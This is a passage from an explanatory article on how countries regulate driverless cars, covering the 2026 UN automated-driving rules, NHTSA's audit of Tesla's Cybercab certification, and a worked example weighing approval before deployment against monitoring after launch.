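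None of these robot standards describes how to show that a vision-language-action model will choose safe movements. ISO/PAS 8800 applies only to road vehicles. A robot maker could use UL 4600's method, but much of the standard's detail concerns vehicles. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, comes closer because it requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Lawyers could argue over whether this includes a network whose weights don't change after sale.

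### Who has to be convinced

The law differs between countries much more than the engineering does. The table shows who decides whether driverless cars may carry the public, as of late 2026.

| Place | Who decides | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The company itself, for the vehicle; some states also require permits | That the vehicle meets federal standards |
| European Union | A national approval authority; member states also regulate use on their roads | That the driving system is free of unreasonable risk |
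| United Kingdom | The government, under an Act of 2024 | That the vehicle is as safe as careful and competent human drivers |
| China | National ministries for the vehicle, and city governments for the service | Compliance with national and local requirements |
| Countries that apply the new UN regulation | A national approval authority | A sound safety case and an audited safety management system |

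In the European Union, the company has to document its tests, and the authority assesses them. The 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk as more overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service. Such an average could hide absurd errors on its own, but the regulation also requires the car to detect traffic signs and obey traffic rules. It covers deliberate attacks less fully, because its security clause concerns unauthorised access to the driving system, and an attacker can put a sticker on a sign without any access to the car.

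The EU's small-series scheme also limited makers to registering 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. A March 2026 amendment removed this limit for cars that park themselves in car parks, as Connected Automated Driving reported in *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), but not for robotaxis.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for authorising vehicles, licensing operators and supervising vehicles in use. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at the firm Shoosmiths, wrote in July that the government still had to draft the secondary legislation and guidance. The Act sets the standard of driving, but companies don't yet have all the details of how to prove that they meet it.

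China is writing its own rule based on the UN text. At a UN meeting in January, its representative said the rule had additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which collects the meeting reports. More detail makes it easier for a company to know whether it has passed, but also to design a car for the listed tests.

### The new UN rules

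On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. There are two texts because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries such as the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. A government that voted for the second text must consider adopting it but can decide against it.

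Makers have to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and performs at least as well as a competent human driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that authorities will audit how companies manage safety, and that companies have to monitor their cars after launch and report on them. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on these measures and the safety case than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

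This flexibility suits a problem that no fixed set of tests can cover, but it puts a heavy burden on the examiners. A draft guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs lets each maker explain how it applies the "competent and careful driver" standard, and ranks no method above the others. Two authorities could therefore accept quite different human benchmarks, and the dispute over Waymo's benchmark showed that the choice matters.

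UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption, but CTV News reported that the secretary of the UN working party told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027. On that timetable, no authority could have approved a car under Regulation No. 185 by early December 2026.

### The Cybercab audit

The United States relies on companies to certify their own vehicles. Tesla certified that its Cybercab, a driverless taxi with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, met all applicable federal safety standards, and began carrying paying passengers in it in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles.

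One federal standard requires a foot control for the brakes, and Tesla's Cybercab has none. NHTSA is examining how far Tesla relied on the view that such rules are not "applicable" to a car without a driver.

On 10 September, the agency followed up with a formal order containing 21 requests. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, reported that Tesla had to answer fully and truthfully under oath or risk penalties of up to $139 million. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. It responded, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found that the public version contained one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

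Amazon-owned Zoox had tried the same route. In 2022 it certified its own robotaxi, which has no manual controls, and then argued with NHTSA for about two years before agreeing to seek an exemption. It received one in summer 2026, with a limit of 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Tesla wants to build Cybercabs by the million, so accepting the same limit would defeat its plan.

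Tesla has a fair point that a brake pedal is useless in a car that nobody drives. NHTSA seems to accept this in principle, since it is working on eight changes to its standards, including one to the rule on brake pedals. But it insists that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes.

The audit concerns pedals, mirrors and the paperwork behind a certificate, not the safety of neural networks. No federal standard tests whether a car recognises a stop sign, so Tesla could win the dispute without showing that the Cybercab can recognise one. NHTSA can investigate missed signs and demand a recall, but only once the cars are on the road.

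States fill part of the gap. California requires permits for driverless cars and for carrying passengers in them. Texas, where the Cybercab started, passed a law in 2025 requiring state authorisation, but that authorisation rests largely on the company's own statements about what its vehicles can do.

### Approval before deployment or monitoring after it

The case for requiring approval before deployment is strongest where an error can kill someone who never agreed to the risk, because a recall after a death can only prevent more deaths. An examiner can also demand evidence that a company would rather keep private, and can do so before the company has a large income to protect and thousands of cars that could share a fault.

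The main objection is that much of the evidence doesn't exist before deployment. A fleet has to drive hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can judge its death rate, and an authority that insisted on such proof would never approve anything. A single approval is also little evidence that later software is safe. And if the cars are safer than human drivers, delay leads to deaths that earlier approval would have prevented.

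Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new service would drive a billion miles in its first year and that human drivers would have 22 fatal crashes over the same distance. Launching now rather than a year later would prevent 11 fatal crashes if the service has half the human rate, but add 22 if it has twice the human rate. Launching now would therefore reduce the expected number of fatal crashes only if the probability that the service is the safer kind is greater than two-thirds.

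Good monitoring changes that calculation. If regulators could recognise the dangerous service and stop it after three months, launching it would add only 5.5 fatal crashes, and a one-in-three chance would be enough. Monitoring is therefore a reason to require less proof in advance, but only if somebody collects and examines the data and has the power to stop the cars. In the United States, usable mileage data are currently available only from Waymo.

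The example also leaves out a third choice, starting small. If the service drove only a tenth of the distance in its first year, the worst case would add about two fatal crashes instead of 22. If the service was safe, about ten fatal crashes would go unprevented, compared with 11 under a full delay. The better choice still depends on how likely the service is to be dangerous. However, driving would produce evidence during the year, so the authority could raise the limit every few months instead of waiting for the year to end.

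The limits on vehicle numbers in Europe and the United States could serve this purpose, although neither rises automatically with a good safety record. A fleet of 1,500 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover 75 million miles annually. At the crash rates of human drivers in Waymo's cities, the fleet would have about 280 injury crashes a year but fewer than two fatal ones. A regulator could learn a great deal about injuries from these results, but would still have to approve any expansion without knowing the fleet's death rate.
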